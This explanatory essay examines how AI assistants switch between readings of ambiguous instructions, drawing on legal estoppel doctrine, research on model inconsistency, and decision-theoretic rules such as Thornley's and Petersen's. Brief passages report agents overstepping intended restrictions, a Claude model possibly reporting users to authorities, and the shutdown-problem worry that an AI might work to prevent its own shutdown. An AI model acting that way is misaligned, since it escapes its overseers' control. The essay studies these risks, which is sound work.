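The exception for mistakes makes the doctrine difficult to automate. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Keathley v. Buddy Ayers Construction, Inc.* (2026), a man in bankruptcy did not tell the bankruptcy court about his injury claim against a construction company. Lower courts threw out his lawsuit because he knew the facts and might have had a motive to hide them. The justices unanimously rejected that test because nearly every debtor who leaves out a claim would fail it, and they told courts to look at all the circumstances. An assistant that blocked every claim that conflicted with an earlier one would repeat the lower courts' mistake, since almost any engineer who misdescribes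 a layover knows what she did that day and could gain from the error.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that dismissing the lawsuit could hurt the man's creditors and give the construction company a windfall, although nobody had misled it. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Gorsuch, doubted that federal courts have clear authority for judicial estoppel. He contrasted it with the older doctrine of equitable estoppel, which protects only someone who relied on the earlier statement and was harmed when it changed. An employer that paid for meals because the engineer described her layover as travel would meet that stricter condition.

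### The duty of consistency in tax law

US tax law has a similar rule, the duty of consistency. In the Ninth Circuit case *Janis v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2006), two brothers had inherited a gallery with almost 500 works of art. For estate tax, they agreed with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on a value of $14.5 million, which included a discount because selling everything at once would depress prices. For income tax, they used the undiscounted value of $36.6 million, which increased the gallery's losses. The IRS had calculated both figures, but the brothers used each where it lowered their tax.

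The appeals court held one of the brothers, Conrad Janis, and his wife to the lower figure. The duty applies if a taxpayer reports something, the IRS relies on it, and the taxpayer tries to change it to the agency's disadvantage after the deadline for reassessing the earlier year has passed. The IRS may then treat the earlier report as true even if it was false. The duty can also bind people whose interests are closely connected to the taxpayer's. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Corporate Distinctness and the Duty of Consistency* (2025) describes a case in which the Tax Court held a company's president to the company's tax reporting.

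The deadline matters because it prevents the IRS from correcting the earlier year. An employer that can take back March's meal payment has less need to block May's overtime claim for the same trip, because it can let the engineer choose a reading and then adjust the total.

A larger difficulty is that the duty doesn't cover pure questions of law when both sides had equal access to the facts, as the Fifth Circuit accepted in *Herrington v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1988). What the engineer did during her layover is a question of fact, but what "work" means in the company's policy is more like a question of law, and the company knows its policy at least as well as she does. A direct copy of the tax rule would stop her from changing her account of the layover, but might let her argue for a new reading of the policy. *New Hampshire v. Maine* is a better model because the Court held the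 state to a definition.

The line between fact and law is also hard to draw. In *Hollen v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2002), the Eighth Circuit applied the duty to the question of who owned a ranch after an invalid transfer, which mixed fact and law. *The Tax Adviser* complains that the application of the duty "has been anything but consistent".

### What an AI service would need

To apply either doctrine, a service would have to record which reading each user relied on and what she gained from it. It would need to recognize her across accounts and channels, and to recognize the same ambiguity when she words it differently. It would also need someone who could listen to her explanation and excuse an honest mistake.

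Even then, she could keep asking. An engineer who requests overtime ten times and gets it on the tenth has never changed her position. Courts handle this through preclusion, which bars a party from bringing the same claim again after a final judgment. The assistant could similarly treat its first answer as final unless she brings new facts. But that answer wouldn't bind her colleagues, who could still ask in the hope of a different reading or use a wording that has worked for someone else.

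Another way to bind users is to make them commit before they know which model they will use. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose this for research in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. The researcher publishes the exact instructions, the planned analysis and a list of eligible future models, then must use the first eligible model released afterward. She can't tune her wording to that model because it doesn't exist yet when she commits.

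The team tested this on tasks where any effect had to be false. In one, models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before such tools were widely available. A setup that produced a false result on one model failed to do so on the next in about 73 percent of cases. In a test the team had registered in advance, six of seven manipulations that had worked on an earlier model failed on the new one. Some manipulations therefore survive, and waiting months for a new model is impractical for settling an expense claim. A company could instead ask its engineers to classify a layover when they book the trip, before they know what dinner will cost or how much email will arrive.

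This kind of commitment doesn't help against someone whose interests never change. An engineer who always eats well and seldom works can choose "travel" once and keep it forever. Her colleague with the opposite habits can choose "work", and the company pays both of them the higher amount.

If only the user is bound to a reading, the company can still pick among readings. If the engineer must treat every layover as travel, but the assistant may still call one work when her receipts are large, she can lose both payments. *Hobgoblin of Little Minds No More* (Hoffer, 2006) argues that, in fairness, the IRS should owe taxpayers a duty of consistency too. Applied to the layover, this would require an assistant that holds the engineer to a reading to use the same reading when it costs the company more.

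## How consistently do current AI systems read ambiguous text?

Two assistants built on different models may read the same expense policy differently, and one assistant may read it differently from one request to the next. Researchers have found both kinds of disagreement many times. There is much less evidence that anyone has profited from them. Most experiments count all changes of answer together, so they don't separate switching, where the assistant moves to another acceptable reading, from changes caused by the order of the options or a plain mistake.

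### Do different models read a rule the same way?

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which five models judged whether chatbot replies obeyed written rules. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each gave one yes-or-no verdict per rule and reply. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published in 2023, a list of principles for training its Claude models. The replies came from WildChat, a collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers tested all the rules on 1,000 conversations and the five most disputed ones on 5,000.

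For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed most often, 94 percent of the time, about a rule requiring a reply to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment. They disagreed 86 percent of the time about a rule on wanting only humanity's benefit, and 21 percent of the time about a rule on freedom of thought and religion, which was among the least disputed.

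A single dissenter counts as a split, so the team also measured entropy, which is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split 4 to 1, and 0.97 when they split 3 to 2. Entropy averaged 0.81 for the equality rule, so the panel must have split 3 to 2 on about half of all the conversations.

Many of these splits are probably about whether the rule applies. Suppose a user asks for help with a spreadsheet and the reply never mentions equality. One judge can find that the reply breaks the rule because it doesn't recognize a right to equality, while another can find that it complies because it doesn't deny that right. He et al. point out that training on a constitution includes no explicit check of whether a rule is relevant. Both verdicts seem acceptable, so the rule is ambiguous, though a few more words could have removed the ambiguity.

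Disagreement between models is a poor guide to whether any one model will change its reading. The team also had a single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, apply each rule using twelve different methods of interpretation. The equality rule, which had divided the panel most, was the most stable of the 56 for this judge, whose verdict on it hardly ever changed with the method. A company with one assistant could therefore get steady verdicts on a rule that divides other models. But if its expenses and payroll assistants run on different models, or if it replaces its model, its engineers will have to deal with the kind of disagreement seen in the panel.

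### Prescribing a method or rewriting the rule

He and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to tell every judge which method of interpretation to use. They adapted the twelve methods from principles that American judges apply to statutes, such as sticking to the ordinary meaning of the words, following the rule's purpose, or assuming that every word adds something. The table gives the panel's average entropy for the five most disputed rules.

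| What the rule requires | No method | "Every word adds something" | Best of the twelve | Worst of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Want only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

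The best method for each rule cut disagreement by a quarter to a third, but nobody could have known in advance which method that would be. For two of the rules, the worst method slightly increased disagreement. A company that had to pick one method for all five rules would have done best with "every word adds something", which cut average disagreement by 23 percent.

Even when no interpretive method was specified, all five judges leaned toward broad readings, which serve a rule's purpose, over narrow ones, which keep to its words. A broad reading can depart far from the text. In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, Nadeem, He and colleagues discuss Anthropic's report that a Claude Opus model might try to contact the authorities about a user's serious wrongdoing. They suggest that the model could have been following a principle about reducing long-run risks to humanity, though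 that principle never mentions reporting anyone.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. A small model generated new wordings, and the researchers kept those that made Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts most consistent across the twelve methods. For five rules, the best rewrites that kept the original meaning cut entropy by 72 to 95 percent on 5,000 new conversations. These results aren't directly comparable with the much weaker ones for prescribing a method, because the rewriting test used other rules and measured how much one judge's verdict depended on the method, not how much five judges disagreed. The test therefore doesn't show that rewriting would have settled the panel's disputes.

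The rewrites worked partly by choosing one reading of ambiguous text. For example, one rule required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version requires only that a reply not promote or condone them. Read strictly, the old rule required every reply to speak out against these things, so a reply that only helped with a spreadsheet would fail. That reply passes the new rule on any reading. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions nevertheless saw no substantial change in meaning.

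Other rewrites went badly wrong. One turned a rule about minimizing long-term risks for humanity into a demand for at least one original song or rhyme that promotes safety. He and his colleagues concede that their procedure improves consistency but doesn't guarantee that the result matches what the rule's author intended, and they recommend a human review at the end. For a short expense policy, it would be easier for the finance department to define "layover" in writing.

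Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to treating the disagreement as noise. They argue that when a panel of models splits over what benefits humanity, the split reflects a question on which reasonable people differ. Agreement among all the models might be worse, because it would create the illusion of a single correct reading. The objection is stronger for moral principles than for expense claims, where staff need an answer and either reading would do. It is also weaker when a named person openly chooses the reading, since much of the complaint is that models choose with nobody accountable. Still, it is a reason not to treat agreement among models as proof that a text is clear.

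### Does one model agree with itself?

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, gave the 138 insurance disputes described earlier to 14 open-weight models and GPT-4. In 2,061 of the 2,070 pairs of a model and a dispute, the model concluded that the insurance covered the loss under at least one of the nine phrasings and that it didn't cover the loss under at least one other.

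A model can contradict itself across the nine phrasings without changing how it reads the policy. Three of the phrasings reverse the meaning of "yes", for instance by asking whether the contractor is *not* covered. Two others offer lettered options in opposite orders. A model that always said yes and always picked option A would find for the contractor five times and against him four times. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model split 5 to 4 on 129 of the 138 disputes, which suggests that it was barely using the policies. On the plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 models each gave the same answer to at least 127 disputes.

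GPT-4 did much better. It reached the same conclusion under at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 disputes, but under all nine in only five. Across all the models, four of the phrasings accounted for about two-thirds of the minority answers, and three of those four involved negation or disagreement. Without the four, about a third of the pairs were unanimous. Much of the instability therefore comes from trouble with "not" and "disagree", and less of it from changes in how the models interpret "landscaping". Either cause is a problem for an insurer, since a claimant who found the right phrasing would get the favorable conclusion.

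None of the 15 were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The researchers also removed the randomness from the models' output, so they couldn't observe a model giving different answers to the same question. Purushothama and colleagues cite an experiment that did observe this, by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme (2025). Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave summaries of court cases to commercial models with a reasoning step and asked which side should win. The same model sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt. Answers to the everyday security questions mentioned earlier were far more consistent, so consistency seems to depend heavily on how contestable the question is.

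Agents that carry out tasks vary too. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 computing tasks, such as setting who may open a directory. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, some background information or a restriction was ambiguous or missing. Five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (software that gives a model tools and context). On the ambiguous and incomplete versions, the agents succeeded at least once in three attempts in 21 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the model, but all three times in only 7 to 12 percent.

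In 14 to 29 percent of cases, the same agent with the same instructions sometimes did what the author wanted and sometimes didn't. Some of the failed runs hit the five-minute time limit or contained ordinary errors. Others may have been reasonable, because the scoring always used the complete version of the task, so an agent that picked a different acceptable reading of an ambiguous goal got no credit. We therefore can't tell from these results how much of the variation came from agents changing their reading of the instructions and how much came from failed attempts at the same reading.

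### One noisy ranking or several steady ones?

An assistant that sometimes buys sturdy chairs and sometimes cheap ones may have a single ranking that it applies carelessly, or it may have two rankings, one for each reading of "good value", and switch between them. A condition called strong stochastic transitivity helps to distinguish these two cases.

Suppose an agent picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. The condition requires it to pick A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. In symbols, if p(A,B) is the probability of picking A over B, then

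p(A,C) ≥ max(p(A,B), p(B,C)) whenever p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least ½.

If each option has a single score and independent noise affects each comparison, A's lead over C is at least as large as its lead over B, so noise should reverse the choice of A over C less often than the choice of A over B.

An assistant that switches between readings breaks the condition. Suppose the purchasing assistant reads "good value" as durable 60 percent of the time and as cheap the rest of the time. It always prefers the sturdy chairs (A) to the same chairs with an added fee (A-), because A is better under both readings. It picks A- over the cheap chairs (B) 60 percent of the time. If its choices came from a single noisy ranking, it would then have to pick A over B every time, but it does so only 60 percent of the time.

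*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models for violations of this kind. The models compared every pair among 50 items on four tasks: which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which person a runaway car should hit. The researchers asked about each pair many times, using four wordings and both orders. For nearly every model and task, the violations were larger than one noisy ranking could explain, and they remained significant within a single wording and order. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

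The team then fitted a statistical model in which each answer comes from one of up to five rankings, with some chance of a random guess. They hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and tried to predict the answers. Using several rankings predicted the answers at least as well as using one in most combinations of AI model and task. The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for cities and jokes. On the dilemmas, the effective number of rankings, which gives little weight to rarely used ones, ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Gemma 4 needed about three rankings for the jokes, however.

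This is close to the pattern that lets the chair dealer profit, in which any of several coherent rankings may decide the next choice. But the rankings aren't necessarily all acceptable. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third in population among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, and no reading of "greater population" could justify both. Chawla and colleagues attribute the extra rankings on factual tasks to confusion about particular items and those on the moral task to plural values. They acknowledge that nobody has confirmed the rankings independently, for example by examining a model's reasoning, and that errors correlated across items could produce a similar pattern.

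They also never included fees, so the data can't show whether a model has a preferential gap or is only close to indifferent. Whether an assistant has one ranking or several may not matter much to the dealer, because an assistant with one very noisy ranking would also drift from A to B and sometimes pay to come back. But it would also occasionally choose A- over A when offered both, which an assistant that only switches readings never does.

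### Models that seem coherent

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports a more reassuring result for twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model chose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favored it every time. The models' choices were also almost free of cycles. Eight models scored at least 0.986 out of 1 for transitivity, and the lowest score was 0.857, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

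The models were much more sensitive to things that shouldn't matter. When both options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favored one position on the list, which is harmless by itself. But adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two over the other. On Buchanan and Foster's scale, 1 means that the odds between the original two stay the same, and 0.5 means a threefold change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 0.5, and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.12, or about a fifteenfold change.

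These findings are compatible with the evidence for several rankings, because the two tests for transitivity differ in strictness. Buchanan and Foster test whether a model's more likely choices ever form a circle. The purchasing assistant that reads "good value" as durable 60 percent of the time would get a perfect score, because it usually picks A over A-, A- over B, and A over B. It fails only the stricter test, which depends on how often it makes each choice. An assistant whose usual choices are consistent can therefore still pay the dealer's fee.

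Buchanan and Foster also corrected for position by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Averaging is a sensible way to find out what a model prefers, but a dealer makes an offer in one order and can choose which. The researchers note that the instability affects the choice only when a model is nearly indifferent, and a dealer has little to gain from two portfolios that are nearly equal in value. Ambiguous instructions could give the dealer more to gain. The sturdy and cheap chairs are six points apart on either reading, so if the order of the offer can change the assistant's reading, a trivial change has a large effect. None of these studies tested whether order can change the reading.

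### Do agents ask what an instruction means?

An agent that notices an ambiguity could ask about it and keep to the answer. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, agents using three of the four harnesses asked a question in only 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs on the ambiguous and incomplete tasks. With the fourth harness, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6 percent. The choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model, so a company might get its existing model to ask more often by changing the harness.

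The agents had particular trouble with ambiguous restrictions. One scheduling task, for instance, forbade using clearly secret material but described the tools for reading profiles as resources for the job. With such restrictions, the agents finished 72 percent of the tasks but respected the intended limits in only 47 percent of runs, compared with 99 percent when the instructions were complete. They mostly went ahead on a reading that the instruction's writer hadn't meant.

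The agents got no replies to their questions in this experiment. To estimate the effect of replies, the researchers replaced each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete task. This raised success from 25 to 32 percent on tasks with an ambiguous goal, and from 34 to 37 percent on those with an ambiguous restriction. The gains are small mainly because the agents rarely asked questions, so they don't show that answers are useless.

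Models differ widely in how often they ask clarifying questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing or unclear information, giving each 100 sessions and a tool for asking questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43 percent of the way through GPT-5.2's actions and halfway through Claude's, by which point an agent may already have acted on a guess. All three models are now several releases old.

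*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes two earlier benchmarks. In one, ten models asked for clarification too rarely, and less appropriately as a conversation went on. In the other, agents tended to invent missing details. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that coding agents given harmless but underspecified instructions acted on the wrong target or did more than the user intended.

Asking more questions would reduce switching only if the AI asked the right person. If an expenses assistant asks the engineer whether her layover was travel or work, it lets her choose the reading, and she can choose differently after each trip. It needs to ask the company and apply the same answer to her colleagues. Most benchmarks avoid this problem because their user is also the principal and has no reason to give a self-serving answer.

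### Has anyone profited?

The experiments on interpretation show that inconsistency creates an opportunity for exploitation, but none of them had anyone try to exploit it. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping" by interested parties, but they measured only how often answers changed and didn't have a claimant search for a prompt that would produce a payout. Buchanan and Foster point out that a counterparty could drain money from a principal whose model has circular preferences, but they made no such trades, and the cycles they found were rare.

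In their text-labeling study, Baumann and colleagues calculated what a hypothetical researcher could obtain by choosing among real models and prompts.

In Anthropic's Project Vend in 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office and was told to make a profit. Customers, most of them Anthropic employees, talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. After one customer questioned the discounts, the model announced that it would end them, but within days it was offering them again.

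Customers gained at the expense of the shop, the deployed agent's principal, because the agent gave in to them too easily. It is harder to describe this as switching between acceptable readings of an instruction. A discount can be part of a plan to make a profit if it brings people back, but giving stock away on request hardly can. Most of the loss looks like error under social pressure, which a clearer instruction might not have prevented.

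The money pump itself would be simple to test. An experimenter could give an agent an ambiguous purchasing instruction, offer it a free exchange in one session and a paid exchange back in another, and count how often it ends up with A-. To attribute the loss to switching, the experimenter must also check that the agent never accepts A- when A is still available, and that some acceptable reading supports each trade. The experimenter should then repeat the test on the same agent with an instruction that specifies whether price or durability matters. If the agent still paid the fee as often, the ambiguity would not be the cause.

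## Does remembering rejected options prevent the loss?

When the chair dealer offers to sell the sturdy chairs back for a fee, the purchasing assistant compares only the two options in front of it, and either is acceptable. It ignores that it recently had the sturdy chairs for free. Thornley proposes a policy under which an agent never chooses anything strictly worse (lower on at least one reading and no higher on any) than an option it has already turned down.

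Once the assistant has swapped the sturdy chairs (A) for the cheap ones (B), the dealer offers the sturdy chairs back for a fee (A-). A- is worse than A on both readings, and the assistant has already turned down A, so it refuses and keeps B. It will refuse the same offer every week, whichever reading it favors at the time.

The policy also works when the dealer allows free changes today and charges for them tomorrow, where looking ahead was not enough. If the assistant keeps A today, it has turned down B, so it won't pay for B tomorrow. If it changes to B, it won't pay to return to A. Either way, it ends up with chairs it could have had for free.

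The assistant can still switch readings. If the dealer offers to change the order back for free, the assistant may accept, because A is not worse than A. It could switch back and forth repeatedly without losing anything, as long as nobody charges for the changes.

### Why the policy never overrides a preference

The policy would be less attractive if it sometimes made the assistant take something it liked less. Thornley proves that this can't happen under three assumptions. The agent's strict preferences must be transitive, so that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. It must know in advance which trades it will be offered. It must also be able to use backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and taking them into account in earlier ones.

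Suppose the agent can take X now or move on to a second step, where it will choose between Y and Z. The proof goes as follows:

1. An agent that foresees the second step moves on only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X.
2. Suppose the policy then makes it act against a preference. For example, the policy forbids Y, which is worse than X, and leaves only Z, although the agent prefers Y to Z.
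3. The agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, so by transitivity it prefers X to Z.
4. Both Y and Z are therefore worse than X, which contradicts the first step.

In the chair example, X is A, Y is A- and Z is B. The policy forbids A-, which leaves B. The assistant has no preference between A- and B, so keeping B doesn't go against any of its preferences.

Thornley notes that the proof extends to larger sets of outcomes. The same reasoning shows that an option the policy permits is never worse than one it forbids. If it were, it would also be worse than the rejected option that ruled out the forbidden one, so the policy would forbid it too. The policy can therefore conflict with a preference only when it forbids everything on offer, which the agent needs foresight to avoid. For instance, suppose an assistant that has given up A can take B now or wait until tomorrow, when the dealer will offer only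 A- and a soured version of B. Using backward induction, the assistant can see that the policy would forbid both of tomorrow's options, so it doesn't wait.

With no history, the assistant might choose either B or A-, but under the policy it always takes B once it has given up A. Gustafsson objects that a past option is a sunk cost, but an agent that follows the policy avoids even his Precaution Money Pump, which assumes that history makes no difference. Thornley adds that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while the debate about AI is about what advanced systems will do. Even if rationality required ignoring the past, a developer could still build an assistant that remembers it.

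### Comparing whole series of trades

Thornley's policy depends only on past options, so an assistant that follows it can miss a sure gain in the future. Suppose the dealer will change A to B for free today, and tomorrow will change B back to the sturdy chairs and include a free set of spare wheels. This improved option, A+, scores 11 for durability and 5 for price. An assistant that keeps A today hasn't broken the policy, because it has turned down only B, which is not better than A. But it ends up with A when it could have had A+.

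John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, had suggested that an agent instead trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. Thornley points out that this policy protects the agent from the original pump, since it never gives up A, but always makes it miss A+.

Thornley later proposed the Caprice Rule, which compares whole series of trades by their final results. The agent rules out a series if another available series ends in a result that scores at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. It then picks arbitrarily among the rest.

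| Series of trades | Result | Durability | Price | Caprice Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the sturdy chairs | A | 10 | 4 | Forbidden, because A+ is better |
| Swap, then keep the cheap chairs | B | 4 | 10 | Allowed |
| Swap, then swap back with the bonus | A+ | 11 | 5 | Allowed |

Both of the allowed series begin with the free swap, so the assistant must swap. If the dealer will charge a fee tomorrow instead of offering a bonus, the rule forbids only the series that ends in A-, and the assistant may keep A or swap it for B and keep B.

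The rule also prevents some waste that involves no second offer. In the earlier example of chairs and desks, an assistant that planned both purchases together would rule out the combination that scored worse on both readings, but one that bought the chairs before hearing about the desks might not.

Wentworth objects that agents rarely know which trades are coming. Thornley answers by treating an uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose the dealer will offer the bonus tomorrow with probability q, and that the assistant would accept it. Swapping today then has an expected score of 4 + 7q for durability and 10 - 5q for price. The expected price score is always above A's 4, but the expected durability score reaches A's 10 only when q is at least 6/7, or about 86 percent. If the bonus is less likely than that, the assistant may keep A. It may regret this if the dealer comes back with the spare wheels,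 but it made no mistake given what it knew.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Sami Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves more general results for a similar rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are still available and acceptable to it, and drops any that was a worse choice than another of them at an earlier step. Once the assistant has given up A, both B and A- are acceptable. But at the start, when A was available, B was acceptable and A- was not, so the assistant keeps B.

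The rule builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for single decisions from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Strong Maximality first removes every option that is worse than another, then every option that the agent values equally with a removed one. It works even for agents whose preferences aren't transitive, as long as those preferences contain no circle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next.

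Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to. An agent that is both is invulnerable. In the chair dealer's pump, the assistant's preferences don't compel it to pay, so being unexploitable wouldn't protect the company, which needs the assistant to be opportunistic.

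When the agent knows which offers are coming, Petersen's rule always leads it to a result that was acceptable at the start. If the agent also reasons backward, a similar guarantee holds when chance affects the offers. Bradley's rule doesn't guarantee this when combined with backward induction, because it doesn't depend on how the plans compared earlier. A resolute agent, which chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it, gets the same protection more simply, but may have to act against its preferences later. An agent following Petersen's rule never has to, because it uses history only to break ties among plans that are already acceptable. *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, a later article by Petersen, characterizes the most permissive rule of this kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences, according to its abstract on PhilPeople.

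The guarantee under uncertainty assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same. An assistant that prioritizes durability on Monday and price on Friday still meets this condition if both readings remain acceptable all week, because its two scales haven't changed, only the way it chooses between them. But if the company cuts its furniture budget on Wednesday and durability stops being an acceptable reading, the assistant's preferences have changed, and the proof no longer covers the whole week.

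### Does the assistant end up with one ranking?

Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences tend to commit to or modify themselves in ways that fill the gaps. Their example is someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If this person has mushroom and trades only for something they prefer, they will refuse anchovy, even when they could later trade it for pepperoni. They would do better to commit in advance to accepting anchovy. Similarly, an assistant that refused to give up A for B could get A+ by adopting a firm preference for B over A.

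An assistant that follows the Caprice Rule has no such reason to fill the gaps in its preferences, because it already makes the free swap and ends up with B or A+. A firm preference would only determine which of the two it gets, and neither is better than the other. It therefore also has no strong reason to resist acquiring a firm preference.

Wentworth also objects to Petersen's rule. The agent somehow picks one of several acceptable plans at the start and, Wentworth argues, behaves from then on as if it had a complete ranking that fits the plan. For example, an assistant that has given up A always takes B over A-, just as it would if it preferred B.

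Petersen replies with a distinction, taken from Bradley, between what an agent's preferences permit, what they require and what the agent actually does. Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five meters away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up. But its preferences permitted either option at the start, and its choice was arbitrary.

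The two are hard to tell apart from a single series of choices. Suppose the assistant swaps A for B, swaps back for free, and then declines B+, an improved version of the cheap chairs that scores 5 and 11. If it judged each offer separately by one complete ranking, it must have valued A and B equally to make both free swaps, so it should have accepted B+. But an assistant that liked A best all along, and knew it could get back to A for free, might have made the same choices.

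The small-improvement test would work better on a series of fresh orders. If the assistant sometimes takes A+ and sometimes B, and still sometimes takes A+ when B+ is added to the list, it isn't indifferent between A+ and B.

Wentworth and Petersen seem to be partly asking different questions. Petersen wants to know which results are open to the agent before it starts, and Wentworth wants to know how it behaves afterward. They care about this because of the shutdown problem, the difficulty of designing a useful AI that doesn't interfere when people try to turn it off. Thornley has proposed giving such an AI a preferential gap between being shut down earlier and later, so that it won't use resources to influence which one happens. Wentworth fears that if the gap closed in practice after the AI's first choice, the AI might then work to prevent or bring about its own shutdown. The company buying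 chairs doesn't have this worry, and would probably be glad if its assistant settled on one kind of chair.

Petersen accepts that gaps can partly close when the agent gets offers it had never considered. Suppose the assistant chooses B over A without knowing that A- will be offered later. When the dealer offers A-, the assistant reliably keeps B, although it has no preference between the two. Petersen proves a limit on this effect when the options fall into separate classes, so that each option is comparable to all the others in its class and to none outside it. The best options in each class then stay open no matter how many new offers arrive. The sturdy and cheap chairs form two such classes as long as the fees are small. But after seven fees, the sturdy chairs are worse than the cheap ones on both readings, so the classes are no longer separate and the proof doesn't apply.

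### When an unforeseen offer leaves nothing acceptable

Suppose the assistant gives up A for B, and a week later the manufacturer stops making the cheap chairs. The assistant must now either get the sturdy chairs from the dealer for the usual one-unit fee (A-, which scores 9 and 3 on the two readings) or leave the company without chairs, which scores 0 on both. Both options are worse than A, which the assistant turned down, so Thornley's policy forbids both.

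If the assistant treats refusal as the default, the staff will have nowhere to sit, even though on either reading A- is better than no chairs. The policy therefore makes the assistant act against a strict preference. This doesn't contradict Thornley's proof, which assumes that the agent knows all the offers in advance. He argues that when an agent loses out because of an offer it couldn't foresee, the fault may lie in its lack of knowledge rather than its preferences.

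Dynamic Strong Maximality handles this case better because it starts with the options available now. It first eliminates having no chairs, which is worse than A-. That leaves A- as the only acceptable plan, so there is no tie to break by looking at past choices. A company could add a similar exception to Thornley's policy, lifting the ban on worse options whenever it would forbid every option.

The company still pays a fee for chairs it once had for free. But a company whose assistant had always put price first would pay the fee too, since that assistant would also have swapped A for B before the cheap chairs disappeared. Petersen makes the same point about unforeseen offers in general, noting that an agent with complete preferences can also discover too late that another path led to something better.

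A dishonest dealer could exploit the exception by offering the free swap, inventing a shortage of cheap chairs and then charging to give back the sturdy ones. Remembering the first offer wouldn't help the assistant, because it would still need chairs. The company would be better protected by a contract that let it reverse the swap for free if the dealer couldn't deliver.

### What the assistant has to store

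Any version of the policy needs a record of the past. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) observes that under resolute choice, later decisions depend on information from parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach. It models the agent as a series of selves that can cooperate, either by ruling out some decisions in advance or by following earlier selves' recommendations to a limited extent. An AI assistant that handles each order in a new session fits this description well. When it gives up the sturdy chairs, it has to record that choice, then read the record and act on it in later sessions.

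Remembering rejected options also makes planning harder. Dynamic programming, a standard planning method, solves the last decision first and reuses that answer regardless of the agent's earlier choices. The assistant can't reuse the answer this way, because whether it may take A- depends on whether it has already turned down A. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* concludes that if an agent's selves cooperate at all, dynamic programming is an auxiliary tool at best.

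The assistant's record of a rejected offer has to include the offer's terms, and either a score on each reading or enough detail to work one out. A note that it "declined sturdy chairs" wouldn't be enough. The record also has to include any fees paid since, because these lower the value of whatever the company ends up with. But the assistant doesn't need to store every refusal. Once it has recorded that it turned down A, it can forget its refusal of A-, because anything worse than A- is also worse than A. For the dealer's offers, two entries are enough, one for A and one for B.

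The record should also show why the option was available and what the company needed at the time. Suppose the assistant turns down a $200 desk in March because nobody needs one. In May a new employee starts, and the same desk costs $220. An assistant that compared only the two prices would treat the May offer as a worse version of the one it had refused, and might buy a less suitable desk instead. The new employee changes the relevant facts, so the March refusal shouldn't count against buying the desk in May. Someone therefore has to decide which changes cancel an old entry, and a dealer will have an incentive to suggest changes that do.

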